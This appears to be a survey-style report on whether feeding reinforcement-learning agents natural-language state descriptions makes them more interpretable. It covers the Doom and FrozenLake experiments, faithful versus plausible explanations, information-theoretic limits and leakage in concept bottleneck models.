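# Natural-language state descriptions and the interpretability of reinforcement-learning agents

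## Agents that receive their surroundings as text

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Most agents take in pixels or lists of numbers, but some take in text. Another program describes the current situation in sentences, and the agent chooses its next action from that description. In *Language is Power*, Schwartz, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2019) used this approach to build agents that play the video game Doom. They did so mainly to improve performance, but added that language could help make agents interpretable. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists a more transparent view of the agent's decision-making among the possible benefits of turning images into words. How far this holds depends on what "transparent" means and where the text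 sits in the system.

### A key, a door and a policy

In a small example game on a grid, a room contains a red key and a locked red door, and the player wins by opening the door. The program that plays is the agent, and everything else is its environment. The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the key lies, whether the door is locked and what is behind the agent. The agent usually receives only part of the state, such as the squares in front of it, and that part is called the observation. The agent chooses an action from a fixed list. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) adapted an older game of this kind into BabyAI-Text, which has six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns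 a number called the reward. In the example game, the reward is 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step.

The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually written π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina et al., 2019) describes the standard goal of learning as finding the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for opening a door on the tenth step is worth about 0.39 at the start. Because this later reward counts towards the total, the agent can learn to fetch the key even though picking it up earns no reward.

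For a game this small, the policy could be a table with one line per state. Larger problems have too many states for that, so the policy is normally a neural network, a long chain of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear steps whose coefficients (the weights) are adjusted by training. The common name for such a policy, a black box, is slightly misleading, because anyone who has the file can print every weight and redo the whole calculation. But they will not recognise any part of the arithmetic as "the door is locked, so get the key". Gross and Spieker (2026) likewise say in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* that people cannot interpret the network's internal computations, so users often cannot tell why it made a particular choice.

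### From a sentence to an action

A describer is a function d that turns an observation o into a text d(o), called the state description. A description-based policy π(a | d(o)) assigns probabilities to actions given this text. The name "state description" is slightly inaccurate, because the text describes only the observation and omits whatever the agent cannot observe. In the key game, d(o) might be "A red key lies two steps to your left. A locked red door is three steps ahead."

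A neural network works with numbers, so the system first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, a list of numbers that is often hundreds long. These numbers usually come from statistics over large collections of text. Luketina and colleagues give the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which should get similar vectors because both appear near words like "venomous" and "exoskeleton". The Doom agents of Schwartz and colleagues fed the vectors into a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that here slides small filters along neighbouring words. Depending on the learning algorithm, the network output either an estimate of future reward or a probability for each action.

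Carta and colleagues let a pretrained language model be the policy. They put the goal, the description and the six permitted commands into one prompt p. For each command a, made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) w₀, w₁ and so on, the model computes

P(a | p) = P(w₀ | p) · P(w₁ | p, w₀) · …

The command's score is the logarithm of this product, and a softmax function turns the six scores into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "turn left" scores −1.2, "go forward" −2.2 and each of the other four −5. Raising e to each score and dividing by the total gives roughly 69% for turning left, 25% for going forward and 1.5% for each of the rest. The agent draws its action from that distribution, the environment returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights. A command with more tokens has more factors below one in its product, so its score depends partly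 on its wording as well as on the situation in the room. Training on rewards can compensate for this.

The describer makes the agent's input readable, but not the computation that follows. A person can check everything up to the point where the words become vectors, including whether the key really is on the left. After that, "red", "key" and "left" are each a few hundred numbers, and the network combines them to produce the 69%. That arithmetic is no easier to follow than the arithmetic of a network that takes in pixels.

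Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, offer a partial way to describe a language model's internal state in English. One adapted copy of the model turns an internal vector into a few fragments of English, and another rebuilds the vector from that text alone. Training rewards a close match with the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt vectors capture about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text is enough to identify the vector. The text could still wrongly describe what the vector does in the computation. Rewarding a close match also does not require the text to be readable. The text stays fluent because training starts from ordinary written summaries and penalises drift from their style.

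### Where the descriptions come from

The simplest way to describe an agent's surroundings in text is with hand-written rules. Schwartz and colleagues divided the Doom screen into patches, counted the objects in each patch and inserted the counts into sentence templates. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026), a lookup table replaces each symbol in a game grid with a word, so the top of the screen becomes the word "wall" repeated. These rules need clean data about the scene, such as a game engine supplies, so they cannot work from camera images alone.

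For camera images, the describer is itself a neural network. *LangNav* (Pan, Panda and colleagues, 2023) presents an agent that follows written directions through images of real homes. An image-captioning model writes a phrase for each direction the agent could walk, and a template puts the angle before it, such as "To your 30 degree right is". A person can read this text as easily as the Doom sentences, but an opaque model wrote the captions, so the reader has to trust that they match the images.

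Some games are already text, so they need no separate describer d. The game's programmer did the describing in advance. Luketina and colleagues name Zork, a commercial text adventure from 1980, and TextWorld, a later framework that generates such games for research.

Since about 2022, such text has most often gone to language-model agents, which receive their situation in a prompt. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of models that predict how textual environments change, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort the text by form. Free description is easy for a language model to produce and use, but little in it enforces consistency or completeness. Structured records, such as lists of named fields, are easier to track and verify. Executable code is stricter still, but it only suits domains with exact enough rules. *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*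 (2025) compares several encodings of the same grid game and reports that a language model suggested actions more accurately from a grid of typed characters than from sentences. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) see the main difficulty in what the words leave out, since a description may not keep enough of the scene for the policy to act well.

In *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, Madureira and Schlangen (2020) write the state as S = f(T), a function of texts, and find a different f in almost every system they survey. Designers of dialogue systems long chose a set of variables by hand and filled in their values as the conversation went on. For agents that follow instructions, researchers mostly had a network compress the sentence into a vector and joined it to a vector for the image. Text-game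 agents commonly compressed text in the same way, sometimes adding a graph of objects and relations that they had built up during play. In summarisation, the state was often just the internal vector of the network that wrote the summary. In most of these systems f(T) is a vector, so a "natural language state representation" is frequently something that nobody can read. Madureira and Schlangen ask for representations that are more linguistically interpretable and better grounded in the environment. They also want researchers to justify their designs and report attempts that made learning worse, since too many papers leave the state signal unclear or undefined.

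### Three places for the text

The way a description connects to the agent's action determines what a reader can learn from the description. In the strictest arrangement, the policy receives no information about its surroundings except the description. BabyAI-Text works this way, and so does the main version of LangNav, where the language model uses captions, the written instructions and a written record of earlier steps to choose a direction.

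The policy can also receive the description alongside the raw observation, as π(a | o, d(o)). Pan and colleagues tried this too, by attaching caption vectors to the image vectors of an older navigation agent. Its success rate in unfamiliar buildings rose from 19.0 to 19.3% with 100 training routes and from 47.1 to 48.8% with the full training set. These gains suggest how useful captions are on average, but don't show whether a given turn depended on one. The describer works from o, so its text contains no information about the surroundings that o lacks, and the policy can ignore it.

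In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for world models, programs that predict the next observation. If the predictor receives the full history as well as a textual summary, it can reach the best possible accuracy even when the summary carries no information. This is because a predictor given a constant string in place of the summary can still predict from the history. Gao and colleagues call designs that provide both inputs "leaky". Their result is about prediction, but the argument extends fairly directly to choosing actions, since a policy that has the raw observation can also do without the text.

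In the last arrangement, the text comes after the action. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, recorded people explaining their moves aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They then trained a separate network to produce similar explanations from a game situation and a move. For a move to the right, it produced an explanation that begins "I had cars to the left and in front of me". The playing agent never receives this explanation. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, instead generate text alongside the action. They add an output to the network that predicts a short description of the agent's position, inventory and goals. Learning to predict this text helps shape the network, but the policy does not read the text to choose an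 action.

### Readable inputs, readable decisions and explanations

An input is interpretable if a person can understand its content, as with the sentence about the key and the door. A decision is interpretable if a person can follow the rule that leads from input to action. The standard example is a decision tree, which checks one condition at a time until it reaches an action. For instance, if the agent isn't holding the key and the key is in view, the agent goes towards it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) separates methods that make the agent's information readable from methods that make its policy readable. An agent can easily have readable information without a readable policy, or the reverse.

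TextCraft is a strategy game in which language models command armies through text. *TextCraft* (Artiles, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a 200-question quiz about real game observations, and all nine answered 96 to 100% correctly. But in the tournament, GPT-6 Astra won 96 of its 100 games, while Gemini 3.1 Pro won 45 and Claude Haiku 4.5 won four. A spectator can read every observation these models received but can't tell from that text how any of them will act on it.

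*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the usual reference for the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A faithful explanation accurately reflects the process that produced the output, while a plausible one convinces people, whether or not it is faithful. If a decision tree sends the agent left, the list of questions and answers along its path is a faithful explanation, because the system chose "left" by following that path. The Frogger sentence is plausible, but its generator receives only the situation and the move, so it would produce the same sentence if the frog had made that move at random. Ehsan and colleagues say that their rationales need not reveal the agent's true decision process.

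An explanation can be plausible and even useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights would misreport what the model relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore reject human judgement as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could recognize a faithful explanation by looking would already understand the model and need no explanation. They also think perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach and propose measuring it by degrees.

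Some necessary conditions for a faithful explanation are easier to test than faithfulness itself. Gross and Spieker tested three language models in seven small environments where software can compute the exact answers. They asked factual questions that an explanation of an action depends on, such as which move is best or whether a position is a dead end. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-size model passed 70%, and a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. A model that is wrong about which move is best can hardly give a faithful account of why an agent chose its move, but even a model that answers these questions correctly may be wrong about why the agent acted.

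## The 2019 argument for readable states and the experiments behind it

In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues gave their Doom agents sentences describing the game state. Most researchers fed a network raw pixels and trusted it to find the useful features by itself. Schwartz and colleagues argued instead for a "semantic representation", which they defined as one that reflects what a state means to an expert, and they thought ordinary language was a good candidate. Only a few sentences of their paper discuss the claim about interpretability, but that claim is the part relevant to this report.

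### Doom in sentences

ViZDoom is a research version of Doom, a 1993 first-person shooting game. It supplies both the ordinary screen image and a segmentation map, which is a stack of grids with one grid for each kind of object. A cell holds 1 if that kind of object covers that spot on the screen and 0 otherwise. A network given this map doesn't have to identify objects from colours and textures.

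The describer takes its object counts from the segmentation map. The vertical and horizontal patches of the screen stand for direction and distance, and for each patch the describer picks at random from ten sentence generators that differ in wording. The text therefore can't contain anything that the map lacks, a limit Schwartz and colleagues chose to keep the comparison fair. The describer could also write "The enemy is too close, watch out!", but that would add a judgement about danger that the picture-based agents never receive.

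Schwartz and colleagues trained their convolutional network, a design called a text-CNN, with two standard algorithms. The first, DQN (deep Q-network), learns Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward after action a in state s. Training shrinks the squared gap between Q(s, a) and

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the possible next actions a′. An older copy of the network supplies the estimate for s′, so that the target doesn't shift at every step.

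PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the action probabilities directly. It makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely, but limits how much one update can change their probabilities. With a typical limit of 20%, raising the probability of such an action from 25% improves the training objective only until the probability reaches 30%.

The agents could move, shoot and collect items, and they earned reward by killing enemies. They had to take cover from fireballs in the scenario Defend the Center and faced charging enemies in Defend the Line, and a "super" scenario mixed the two. Schwartz and colleagues used the same training settings for every kind of input and chose the network sizes that worked best for the images. They also filled the super scenario with useless items, which made the task harder for the text agents. Their descriptions grew to more than 250 words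 on average, while the images stayed the same size.

### What the text agents gained

Averaged over five training runs, the text agents generally earned more reward than the agents given raw images or segmentation maps. Their lead shrank as the scenarios became harder, and in Defend the Line with DQN, text had no clear advantage over segmentation maps. DQN did better with segmentation maps than with raw images, while PPO did better with raw images. When Schwartz and colleagues scattered useless objects through Defend the Center, every kind of agent got worse. The raw-image agents' reward fell the least, but it was much lower to begin with.

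Schwartz and colleagues credit some of the text agents' robustness to the counting. This is plausible, but it makes the benefit of language itself harder to judge. A description that mentions two monsters on the near left gives the agent a total that a network working from the map has to learn to compute. A plain list of counts would provide the same total, but the experiments did not include an agent that received one. The results show that a well-chosen summary helped, but not whether it had to be in English.

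Schwartz and colleagues write that natural language "can contribute to establishing interpretable agents". Under future work, they write that an accountable system "can explain why it acts in a certain way" and that turning states into language could help people judge how competent an agent is. They ran no experiments on these ideas. In their closing discussion, they use "interpret" in a different sense, concluding that language representations "help interpret the state of an agent, improving its overall performance". Their evidence for this is the agent's score, so any interpretation happened inside the network.

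They acknowledge two drawbacks. Someone must be able to describe the state exactly, and a description may leave out things that "the designer may not realize are necessary". Such omissions affect the reader as well as the agent. If a describer for the key-and-door game never mentioned whether the door was locked, the agent would keep walking into locked doors, and a person with only the description could not tell why.

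Schwartz and colleagues expected language to be most useful where the information is already in words or is hard to express any other way, such as analysts' comments on a stock or a doctor's impression of a patient. In such cases people can read the input without anyone building a describer.

### A frozen lake without colour

Rahman and Xue (2024), in *Natural Language-based State Representation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-written describer with pretrained models. They used FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent must cross ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. The standard version gives the agent its true state, but they gave it a picture of the board.

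In their system, LLaVA, a model that takes in images and writes text, first describes the picture. A language model then rewrites the description and can follow instructions such as leaving out colour. A Sentence Transformer, a type of neural network, converts the resulting passage into a single fixed-length vector, and PPO trains the policy on this vector. The comparison agent processes the picture with a three-layer convolutional network and otherwise uses the same settings.

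Both agents reached the top score of 1.0 over three training runs. Rahman and Xue then changed the look of the ice, which had been sky blue, and tested the agents without retraining them. The text agent kept its score, while the image agent failed almost completely. The difference is real, but the test changed a feature that the rewriting step can remove. A new arrangement of holes would have been a harder test of how well the policy used its descriptions.

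Rahman and Xue contradict themselves on whether the text agent also received the image. They call the text vectors "additional inputs to our agent, complementing the RGB images", but shortly afterwards they say the text agent receives a description "instead of an image". If it received both, the description was not its only source of information about the state.

Almost everything else in the paper fits the second version. The system diagram shows the text vector as the agent's observation. The two agents differ only in an input layer for "images or text embeddings", and the abstract presents text as an alternative to images. The test result is weaker evidence for the same reading. If the text agent had also received the image, the unfamiliar ice that ruined the image agent's performance would have changed part of its input, and its score would probably have dropped at least a little. The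 description was therefore very likely the agent's only input, though only the code could confirm this.

Even so, the policy receives a single vector, while a person reads a paragraph. Rahman and Xue did not measure whether details such as the position of a particular hole survive the compression, so the score of 1.0 shows only that the vector kept enough information to win.

Rahman and Xue make a bolder claim about interpretability than Schwartz and colleagues did. They argue that the policy is a black box because people find it hard to understand why an image leads to an action. They call the language description "inherently interpretable" and conclude that "the resulting policy is more interpretable", but no experiment in their paper supports extending the claim from the description to the policy.

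### The argument in four premises

Neither paper sets out the argument step by step. To get from readable text to a more transparent agent, it needs something like the following premises:

1. People can read the state description.
2. The agent acts on the state description.
3. The words mean the same to the agent as to the reader.
4. Whoever can read what an agent acts on understands the agent better.

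If all four are true, people should understand such an agent better than one whose input they can't read.

The first premise doesn't by itself favour text over images, because people can also look at pictures. Most would probably take in a FrozenLake board faster from an image than from a paragraph. But the image doesn't show which of its features the network relies on. The image agent turned out to depend heavily on the colour of the ice, which nobody could have known by looking at the board. Any advantage text has over images here comes mostly from the details the describer has already left out. The case for text over a long list of sensor readings is simpler, because most people can't make sense of the list at all.

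The second premise depends on what input the agent receives. It holds for the Doom agents, whose network received only the description, and very likely for FrozenLake. But an agent can act on a description without using all of it. A Doom agent that ignored every patch except the middle one would still satisfy the premise, and a reader could waste a lot of time studying the other patches.

High reward gives some support to the third premise, since an agent that wins must be getting something useful from the words, but that may differ from what a reader gets from them. For example, the system of Nasir and colleagues learns to predict a short text about its own situation, and one line of that text describes the effect of the last action as "closer", "farther" or "same". The training label is "closer" when the agent's own estimate of future reward has risen by more than a small threshold, but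 most readers would take the word to refer to distance. An agent that walks away from the goal to fetch an object it needs could therefore be labeled "closer". In that system the text is an output, but the same line would mislead a reader just as easily if a policy received it as input.

The fourth premise has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, understanding the agent better means knowing what information it had. This follows almost directly from the other three premises, and it is useful. If the description never mentions the lock, someone who reads it and knows the room can see why the agent kept trying the door. Saulières claims about this much for human-readable versions of a task, saying that they let users understand the information available to the agent, its actions and how its environment works.

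On the strong reading, the person can also tell why the agent chose one action over another, or what it will do next. Accountability in the sense of Schwartz and colleagues requires the strong reading, and so does Rahman and Xue's conclusion about the policy. The first three premises don't establish this reading, so someone would have to test it on people.

### Better scores and better understanding

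Both studies measured reward, either on the original task or after a change to the environment. Neither had anyone read a description and predict, explain or correct anything. The reward scores can't replace such a test, because an agent's performance and a person's understanding of the agent can vary independently.

In the Doom experiments, the agents' rewards did not reflect how easily a person could read the state descriptions. Schwartz and colleagues varied the number of horizontal patches from 3 to 31, and the rewards hardly changed. With 31 patches, though, a description ran to more than 400 words. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would need over 100 seconds to read it, and it covers a single moment of a shooting game. Similarly, both FrozenLake agents scored 1.0 in training, even though a person can read one agent's input as sentences and the other's only as a picture.

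Researchers have tested understanding more directly in related work. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched two AI agents in a simulated search and rescue mission and received text explanations of the agents' behaviour. The participants judged whether each explanation was reasonable and helpful. They also predicted what the agent would do next, which is the most informative task because it has a right answer.

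*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised study of 70 people, of whom 37 received explanations and 33 did not. Participants had to work out which features of the agent's surroundings had led it to do something unexpected or undesirable. The study measured accuracy, satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately, which is sensible because people can be satisfied with an explanation that hasn't helped them. Both studies tested explanations that accompany an agent, whereas the 2019 argument depends on people being able to understand the agent from its ordinary input.

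A comparable test for state descriptions could give one group the text and another group the screen image, and ask both to predict the agent's next action. But participants might score well because they understand Doom, even if they don't understand the agent. Someone who reads that a monster is close on the left will guess that the agent turns left and shoots, because a sensible player would do that, and if the agent is any good, the guess will often be right. It would therefore be more useful to score the cases where the agent does something odd.

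### The claim in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still claim that natural-language states make agents easier to interpret, but most of them measure something else. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports better generalisation from Rahman and Xue's experiment, the main one it describes in support of turning images into words.

Feng et al. (2025), in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, put much of the learning process into words. They create language versions of the policy, of the value function, which estimates how good a situation is, and of the Bellman equation, which links the value of one situation to the value of the next. They say their experiments on mazes, tic-tac-toe and the board game Breakthrough demonstrate interpretability, among other qualities. Unlike the 2019 proposal, theirs aims to make the agent's evaluation of a situation readable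 as well as the situation itself.

Some newer work checks whether the text is true. Gao and colleagues call their textual summaries interpretable because people can inspect them and compare them with the facts. They automate this comparison by matching the facts in each summary against the simulator's record. On this measure, their method improved the summaries by up to 57%. Their training also rewards summaries with a larger share of facts whose removal makes the prediction worse. This helps with a weakness in the second premise by discouraging text that the model doesn't use. But the model predicts observations and doesn't choose actions, and no people took part in the evaluation. The summaries are also lists of facts in JSON, a data format that suits programmers better than the general public.

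*Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) also tests mainly for accuracy. Its agent plans inside a learned model of its environment, and a translator turns the plan into English before the agent acts. In environments without randomness, the translations accurately described what the agent went on to do. A person could use such a translation to stop a household robot before it throws away the wrong thing. Barker and Leonetti write that translations cover the "what" of a plan, and they hope to build explanations later that would cover the "why".

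Nasir and colleagues make a larger claim from less direct evidence. They describe their predicted text as a readable account of what the agent believes at every step. They measured rewards, and their method beat ordinary PPO on all 15 tasks of medium difficulty. They also trained small programs called probes to recover facts from the agent's internal vectors. The probes recovered facts such as whether the target was visible more easily from these vectors than from the ordinary agent's, and Nasir and colleagues conclude that the vectors are "much more explainable". But a probe learns from many labelled examples, which a person reading the text doesn't have. It can also recover a fact that has no effect on the agent's choice.

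Evidence that text improves performance has kept growing. In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained agents on four visual tasks, with and without captions added to the images, and the captions helped on all four. On a task about finding the longest path, the agent with images alone made little progress, while the agent with captions quickly came close to the best possible reward. The agents with captions still received the images, so the captions were not their only source of information.

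*State Design Matters* (2026) likewise finds that how designers represent a state is decisive for the performance of language-model agents, separately from the information the state contains. This supports the general idea behind the Doom experiments, where the text agents did well with no more information than the maps contained.

*ReShap* (2026) offers a policy that people can interpret, but the state features that go into it have no explicit meaning. To address this, it proposes using vision-language models to produce meaningful features. It also includes an experiment with human participants, but lists as a limitation that the experiment covered only one policy in one environment.

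Experiments with people are uncommon across explainable AI. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which only 128, or 0.7%, tested their method on people. That figure is probably too low, because the search missed human studies that weren't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract. Smaller surveys cited by Suh and colleagues found higher rates. In one, 8 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included user testing, and in another, about a fifth of 300 papers did.

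Suh and colleagues also noticed that many researchers justify skipping it by implying that their method is "intuitively obvious" because it uses natural language or keeps its explanations short. Suh and colleagues reply that even a brief text in a person's native language can be confusing. The Doom descriptions were long, with hundreds of words about which objects are in which patch of the screen.

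## What a readable input guarantees about the agent

If the state description is the agent's only input, the agent must choose its action with the same probabilities in any two states that are described identically. For example, if two rooms differ only in the colour of the door and the describer writes the same sentence for both, the policy can't respond to the colour. A person can know this without inspecting the network, and it holds however large or badly trained the network is. This guarantee is the strongest support for the 2019 argument.

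### Information that the description loses

Information theory makes the point exact. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits that knowing X reveals about Y on average. It is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when, for example, X gives away the result of a fair coin toss. The data-processing inequality is about information that passes through several steps. Whatever the later steps do, they can't restore what an earlier step dropped. As *Quantum information theory* puts it, "once information has been lost, it is gone forever". With O for the observation, D for the description and A for the action, the inequality is

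I(A;O) ≤ I(D;O).

The action can't carry more information about the observation than the description does. *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) gives a short proof of the general result. For an agent, it splits the information that D and A together carry about O in two ways:

I(O;D,A) = I(O;D) + I(O;A | D) = I(O;A) + I(O;D | A).

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who already knows the description learns nothing more about the observation from the action, because the policy's only input is the description, so I(O;A | D) is 0. The last term, I(O;D | A), can't be negative, so I(O;D) must be at least as large as I(O;A).

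The step I(O;A | D) = 0 is more useful to a reader than the inequality. It means that no change in the surroundings can alter the action probabilities as long as the description stays the same. The inequality's upper limit rarely rules anything out, because a long description may hold hundreds of bits, while an action chosen from eight options can carry at most three.

### When the guarantee holds

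The policy must have no second input. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) shows that some of the inequalities that hold for a simple chain fail in an image network whose "skip connections" carry data from early layers past the middle ones. An agent that sees the screen as well as the description has a similar bypass, so it matters whether the text vectors of Rahman and Xue replaced the image or complemented it. Other routes are easier to overlook. An agent that keeps learning while in use gets information about its surroundings from its rewards, and any agent can get it from a list of permitted commands that includes "open door" only when the door is unlocked.

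If the policy remembers earlier descriptions, the guarantee applies to the whole history, and the reader has to read all of it, because a colour mentioned ten steps ago may still affect the action. A history can also reveal something that no single description contains. If the describer in the key-and-door game never mentions locks, an agent that tries the door and then reads the same description again can still work out that the door is probably locked. If the agent remembers earlier images, the descriptions no longer limit the information it can use.

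The describer must also stay fixed. It may pick its wording at random, but retraining it may make it include details it used to omit. Training it on the agent's rewards is riskier still, because doing so favours any text that helps the policy, even if the help comes from a choice of words that no reader would notice.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

Under these conditions, if the descriptions never include colour, a reader knows that the agent can't use colour directly. The description also helps to locate mistakes. If the agent walks away from the key, a person can compare the text with the room. If the text puts the key on the wrong side, the error is in the describer's perception. If the text is correct and contains everything the agent needed, the error is in the policy's choice of action. If the text is correct but leaves out the key, the fault is in the describer's design.

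Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a test that makes this separation easy to see. A program checks a picture of a completed Sudoku board to see whether each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. The board is valid if all 27 answers are yes. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a program that applies this rule perfectly will still reject about 24% of valid boards. All of those mistakes come from misreading the picture, and a person can find them by checking a few doubtful answers instead of the whole board. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that some newer systems have the same design, in which a language model answers fixed questions and a written rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action.

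A person can also correct the description before the policy acts on it, for example by changing "key on the left" to "key on the right". The closest evidence comes from models that use named facts as an intermediate step instead of sentences. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a model that identifies 200 bird species from features such as wing colour. Its accuracy rose from about 72% with no corrections to 97% after five. Part of that gain comes from a design in which correcting one feature also updates the model's estimates of related ones. An otherwise similar model that treats the features as independent reached only 77%.

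*Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately undertrained agents and then corrected a random subset of the facts they acted on. After correction, its method for choosing which facts an agent should use led to 87% more reward than the alternative methods in MiniGrid, a family of grid games, but only 0.5% more in the Atari game Boxing.

In both studies the corrections came from stored correct answers, whereas real people make mistakes. When Park made 20% of the corrections wrong, the bird model's accuracy, averaged over all stages of correction, fell from 99% to 82%. It recovered to 94% once the model allowed for errors at that rate.

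Correcting an error in a state description can make the agent perform worse. Suppose a describer always writes "two steps" when the key is three steps away. A policy trained on these descriptions learns to take three steps when given "two". If a person changes the text to "three", the agent may walk too far.

### A policy in 27 rows

How much a person can learn about the whole policy depends on the number of possible descriptions. In a simplified Doom, the describer divides the screen into left, centre and right, and says whether each patch holds nothing, a demon or a medikit, which restores health. If it always uses the same wording, it can produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 descriptions, which convey at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits, about the screen. Anyone can give the policy all 27 and write down what it does. Some of the rows, with invented actions, might look like this:

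| Left | Centre | Right | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| demon | nothing | nothing | turn left |
| nothing | demon | nothing | shoot |
| nothing | demon | medikit | shoot |
| demon | nothing | medikit | turn right |

The last row shows that this agent will turn its back on a demon to get a medikit, which a spectator might never see. If the policy chooses at random, each row can list the probability of each action instead. The full table covers everything the network can do, so nobody has to understand the network itself. In a case this small, a readable input does make the agent's decisions interpretable.

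The table soon becomes unmanageable. A policy that uses the last four descriptions needs 27⁴ = 531,441 rows. With 31 patches, the largest number Schwartz and colleagues tried across the Doom screen, there are 3³¹ (about 6 × 10¹⁴) possible descriptions, and reading one row per second would take about 20 million years. The policy as a whole is therefore unreadable, even though each input is a readable list of 31 simple facts.

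A short rule, such as "turn towards the nearest demon", can produce a huge table, but a person can find the rule only if the policy's workings are readable. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents to have such workings. The agents receive named facts about objects, such as their positions, and calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small network learns to act on these, and a decision tree then replaces the network. On nine Atari games, the agents scored about as well as agents that learned from images, or better. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents the object data ready-made, so the results provide little evidence about errors of perception.

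### Recovering facts that the description omits

An agent can't use an omitted fact directly, but it may be able to infer it. Suppose a describer says whether a door is locked but never mentions its colour. Half the doors are locked and half are red, and 90% of the time locked doors are red and unlocked doors are blue. Without the description, there is one bit of uncertainty about the colour. With it, the remaining uncertainty is

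−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The description therefore conveys about 0.53 bits of information on a colour it never mentions. Several clues can convey more. If three mentioned facts each match the colour 90% of the time and their errors are independent, together they convey about 0.86 bits, and a majority vote among them gives the right colour 97% of the time.

If someone repaints a locked door blue and the description stays the same, the agent's action probabilities stay the same. But a designer who left out colour to make the agent treat red and blue doors alike may not get that result. The agent can still treat them differently in most rooms without violating the guarantee, because it can treat locked and unlocked doors differently.

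Delfosse and colleagues found that agents use such stand-ins even in a game as simple as Pong. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can position its own paddle by watching the opponent's. An agent trained on images played well until the researchers hid the opponent, and then it failed to catch the ball. A description that gave the opponent's position but left out the ball would probably still let an agent play quite well. Because their own agents used named facts, the researchers could remove the opponent's position from the distance calculations and make the agents rely on the ball.

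The guarantee also covers only the exact string, while a reader usually remembers a summary. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), which measures how much an agent's actions influence later states, gives the example of a grid position that can appear as "the agent is at (1,2)" or "located at x=1, y=2". A method that counted every distinct string as a separate state became much less accurate once a language model had reworded the observations. If the simplified Doom describer had ten wordings for each patch, its 27 situations would become 27,000 strings, and the inequality would allow a policy to treat two wordings of the same situation differently.

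### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

The gap between what a person reads and what a network receives is a central problem for concept bottleneck models. These models, most of which classify images, first predict named features called concepts, such as "black wings", and then predict the answer from the concepts alone. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual reason for trusting them: all the information passes through the concepts, so they should explain the prediction well. The argument for making a state description the agent's only input is essentially the same.

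But many of these models pass on a number. A "hard" model passes 1 if the bird has black wings and 0 if it doesn't, and a "soft" model passes a probability such as 0.93. A person reads "black wings" in either case, but the soft model can use 0.93 for one black-winged species and 0.97 for another. Researchers call this leakage, because the number carries information beyond what its label describes.

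In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that ordinary training requires each internal value to predict its concept but doesn't stop the value from containing other information. They write the missing requirement as I(Z;X | C) = 0, where X is the image, C the true concept and Z the internal value that stands for it. On MPI3D, a set of object pictures, a standard model predicted every concept correctly and named the object's shape with 99.9% accuracy. When Almudévar and colleagues penalised information that the concepts didn't explain, shape accuracy fell to 24.9% at the strictest setting. So most of the standard model's success depended on information that a person reading the concepts wouldn't have seen. The effect was much smaller for birds, where accuracy fell from 77.6% to 73.5%.

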